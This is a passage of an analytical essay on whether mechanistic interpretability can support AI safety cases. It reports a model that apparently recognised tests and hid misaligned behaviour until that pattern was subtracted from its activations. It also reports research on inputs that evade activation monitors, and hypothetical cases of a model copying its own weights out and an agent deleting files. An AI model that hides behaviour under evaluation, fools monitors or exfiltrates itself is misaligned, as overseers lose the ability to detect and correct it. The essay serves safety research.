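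Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument for believing in things like electrons. Nobody has seen an electron with the naked eye, but theories about electrons make accurate predictions, which would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed. Neural networks also make accurate predictions about data they weren't trained on, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that the networks' representations correspond to something in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the activations are representations, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the truth.

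This is a good reason to doubt that a successful account is pure invention. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the ur-explanation is unique, which the argument doesn't establish. If two accounts predict the activations equally well, the success of one is no more miraculous than that of the other. One tiny XOR network had tens of thousands of readings consistent with its activations.

Research on networks that learn group operations, a topic in abstract algebra, illustrates the problem. One team explained these networks in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different algorithm. A third team, which included Jaburi, then showed that both explanations were incomplete and fitted them into a broader account. An auditor who had used the 2023 explanation would have relied on an incomplete account, even though a realist can see this sequence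 as progress towards a single truth.

This realism still allows people's interests to shape explanations in several ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the ur-explanation for a particular range of inputs, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for others. They also accept that the best explanation for someone depends on what that person already understands and wants to do. A person who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs more precision than one who only wants to steer it. They restrict mechanistic explanations to the model itself, whereas people use it as part of a larger system with tools and sometimes other models.

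Pragmatists treat explanations as tools for prediction and control, and don't ask which one is true. Méloux and colleagues take this view, as does Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems where it can measure progress.

The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. Anthropic's researchers suspected that it recognised the tests, so they subtracted from its activations a pattern associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They learned that the zero was misleading without having to say where the mechanism for recognising tests begins or ends. But they had to assume that the subtraction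 hadn't caused the misaligned behaviour in some other way, such as by making the model generally less careful.

A tool that helps with one problem may not help with another. Nanda's team expected probes built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

Realists and pragmatists may be closer than they seem. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a recent theorem shows that people can match any suitable algorithm to a network if they are free enough in how they connect its steps to the activations. Most of us still feel that some networks don't really carry out some algorithms, and the paper traces this feeling to what we expect of a good explanation. For example, if a child seems to have learned a general rule for judging whether things are the same, we expect her to manage a new version of the task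 with shapes and arrows. If she couldn't, we would conclude that the first test hadn't shown that she had learned the rule.

On this view, calling a mechanism real is partly a prediction about new cases. A safety case needs such predictions, but they are only predictions that what the audit found will persist, and several explanations could support them equally well.

An auditor could support an absence claim by checking a complete list of the system's parts for dangerous ones. The list doesn't have to be the only correct one, because a complete list under another valid division would work just as well. Even a complete and unique list wouldn't help if the danger weren't a separate part, as with the chess program that plays discovered attacks without having any component for them.

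### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Philosophers call a state or behaviour multiply realisable if different mechanisms can produce it. A calculator, for example, can add with gears or transistors. Some critics of interpretability argue that harmful behaviour in neural networks is multiply realisable, so that finding one mechanism for it gives little protection against the others.

A 2024 experiment supports them. Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to a monitor. They evaded every kind of monitor they tried, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and still got the model to comply more than 90% of the time. After retraining a monitor to recognise the earlier attacks, they could find a new attack, and they did this more than 70 times.

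The objection is stronger against recurrence and coverage than against uniqueness. If many mechanisms can produce a lie, the one in a test model may differ from the one in a commercial model, and an auditor who has ruled out one mechanism may have left many others unchecked. Uniqueness could still hold, because each network could have one correct explanation even if no two produced a behaviour in the same way.

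But an auditor can get useful warnings from the mechanisms a model ordinarily uses, even if it could use others. Bailey and colleagues had to search for activations that would fool the monitor, and the model might seldom have produced them without that search. To claim that a mechanism is absent, the auditor also needs a reason to think that neither an attacker nor training has pushed the model towards one that the auditor's search would miss.

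### Is the search for mechanisms misguided?

Some critics would give up on mechanisms altogether. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and the article argues that its behaviour probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A short explanation is likely to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

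This is a strong argument against relying on a short explanation to claim that something is absent. It is less convincing against relying on one for a warning, because a warning has to be right only about the case that triggered it, and an incomplete explanation can be enough for that.

The article also argues from the field's record that the returns from interpretability have been roughly nonexistent. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The article's conclusion was harsh in May 2025 and is now out of date, since researchers have used activations to find faulty training data and to catch lies that the text didn't reveal.

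The article recommends representation engineering as an alternative. This method looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change behaviour, without trying to explain each component. An auditor using it doesn't have to say where a mechanism ends, but the safety case still needs persistence and coverage, because a pattern for honesty can also stop working in new settings or miss some kinds of lie.

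### Can a named harm settle what to look for?

A defender of audits could accept that mechanism boundaries depend on what someone wants to explain. They could reply that a safety case already settles what to explain, because it specifies a harm, and that harm determines which phenomenon the auditor has to study.

This works well when people can agree on whether the harm has happened. Suppose the harm is a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. One auditor might include the component that recognises an unguarded computer in the mechanism, while another treats it as part of the surroundings. They would still agree on which outcomes count as harm, so each could point out a route to harm that the other had missed.

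When the harm isn't specified, two people can draw very different conclusions from the same search of the same model without either making a mistake. In the invented 20% case, there was a 2% chance that the model deceived people in the way the search covers and an 8% chance that it deceived them in some other way. If the search raises no alarm, someone who counts only the covered kind as deception would put the chance of it at 0.1%, down from 2%, while someone who counts every kind would put it at 8.2%, about 80 times as high. After an alarm they would nearly agree, with figures of 64% and 70%.

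A safety case can name a harm and still leave an important term undefined. In one safety case, Google DeepMind argued that a model couldn't scheme against people because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the case never defines "basic" situational awareness, so outsiders can't check whether the tests cover it. DeepMind tested behaviour, but an auditor searching activations for an undefined kind of deception would have the same problem.

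A safety case can also define the harm too narrowly. Barrett and colleagues adapted part of DeepMind's argument for their fictional robotics company and noticed that one of the argument's claims didn't account for harm that a model could do without stealth. The claim could be true even if a coding agent openly deleted a customer's files. They treated this omission as an objection that the argument had to answer.

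In both cases, the developer can improve the safety case by writing a better definition. That won't be enough if people disagree about what is harmful. Suppose a shop's AI assistant never mentions that a cheaper product would do the same job. The shop calls this selling, and a consumer group calls it deception. Both could sign a safety case in which the developer claims that the assistant will not deceive customers, but they would want an auditor to look for different things inside it. They couldn't find out who is right by experimenting on the network.

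The auditor can at least report a result for each definition. If the chance of deception is acceptably low under both, the shop can use the assistant while the argument over definitions continues. If it is acceptably low only under the shop's definition, whoever approves the assistant has to decide whether customers are entitled to hear about the cheaper product.
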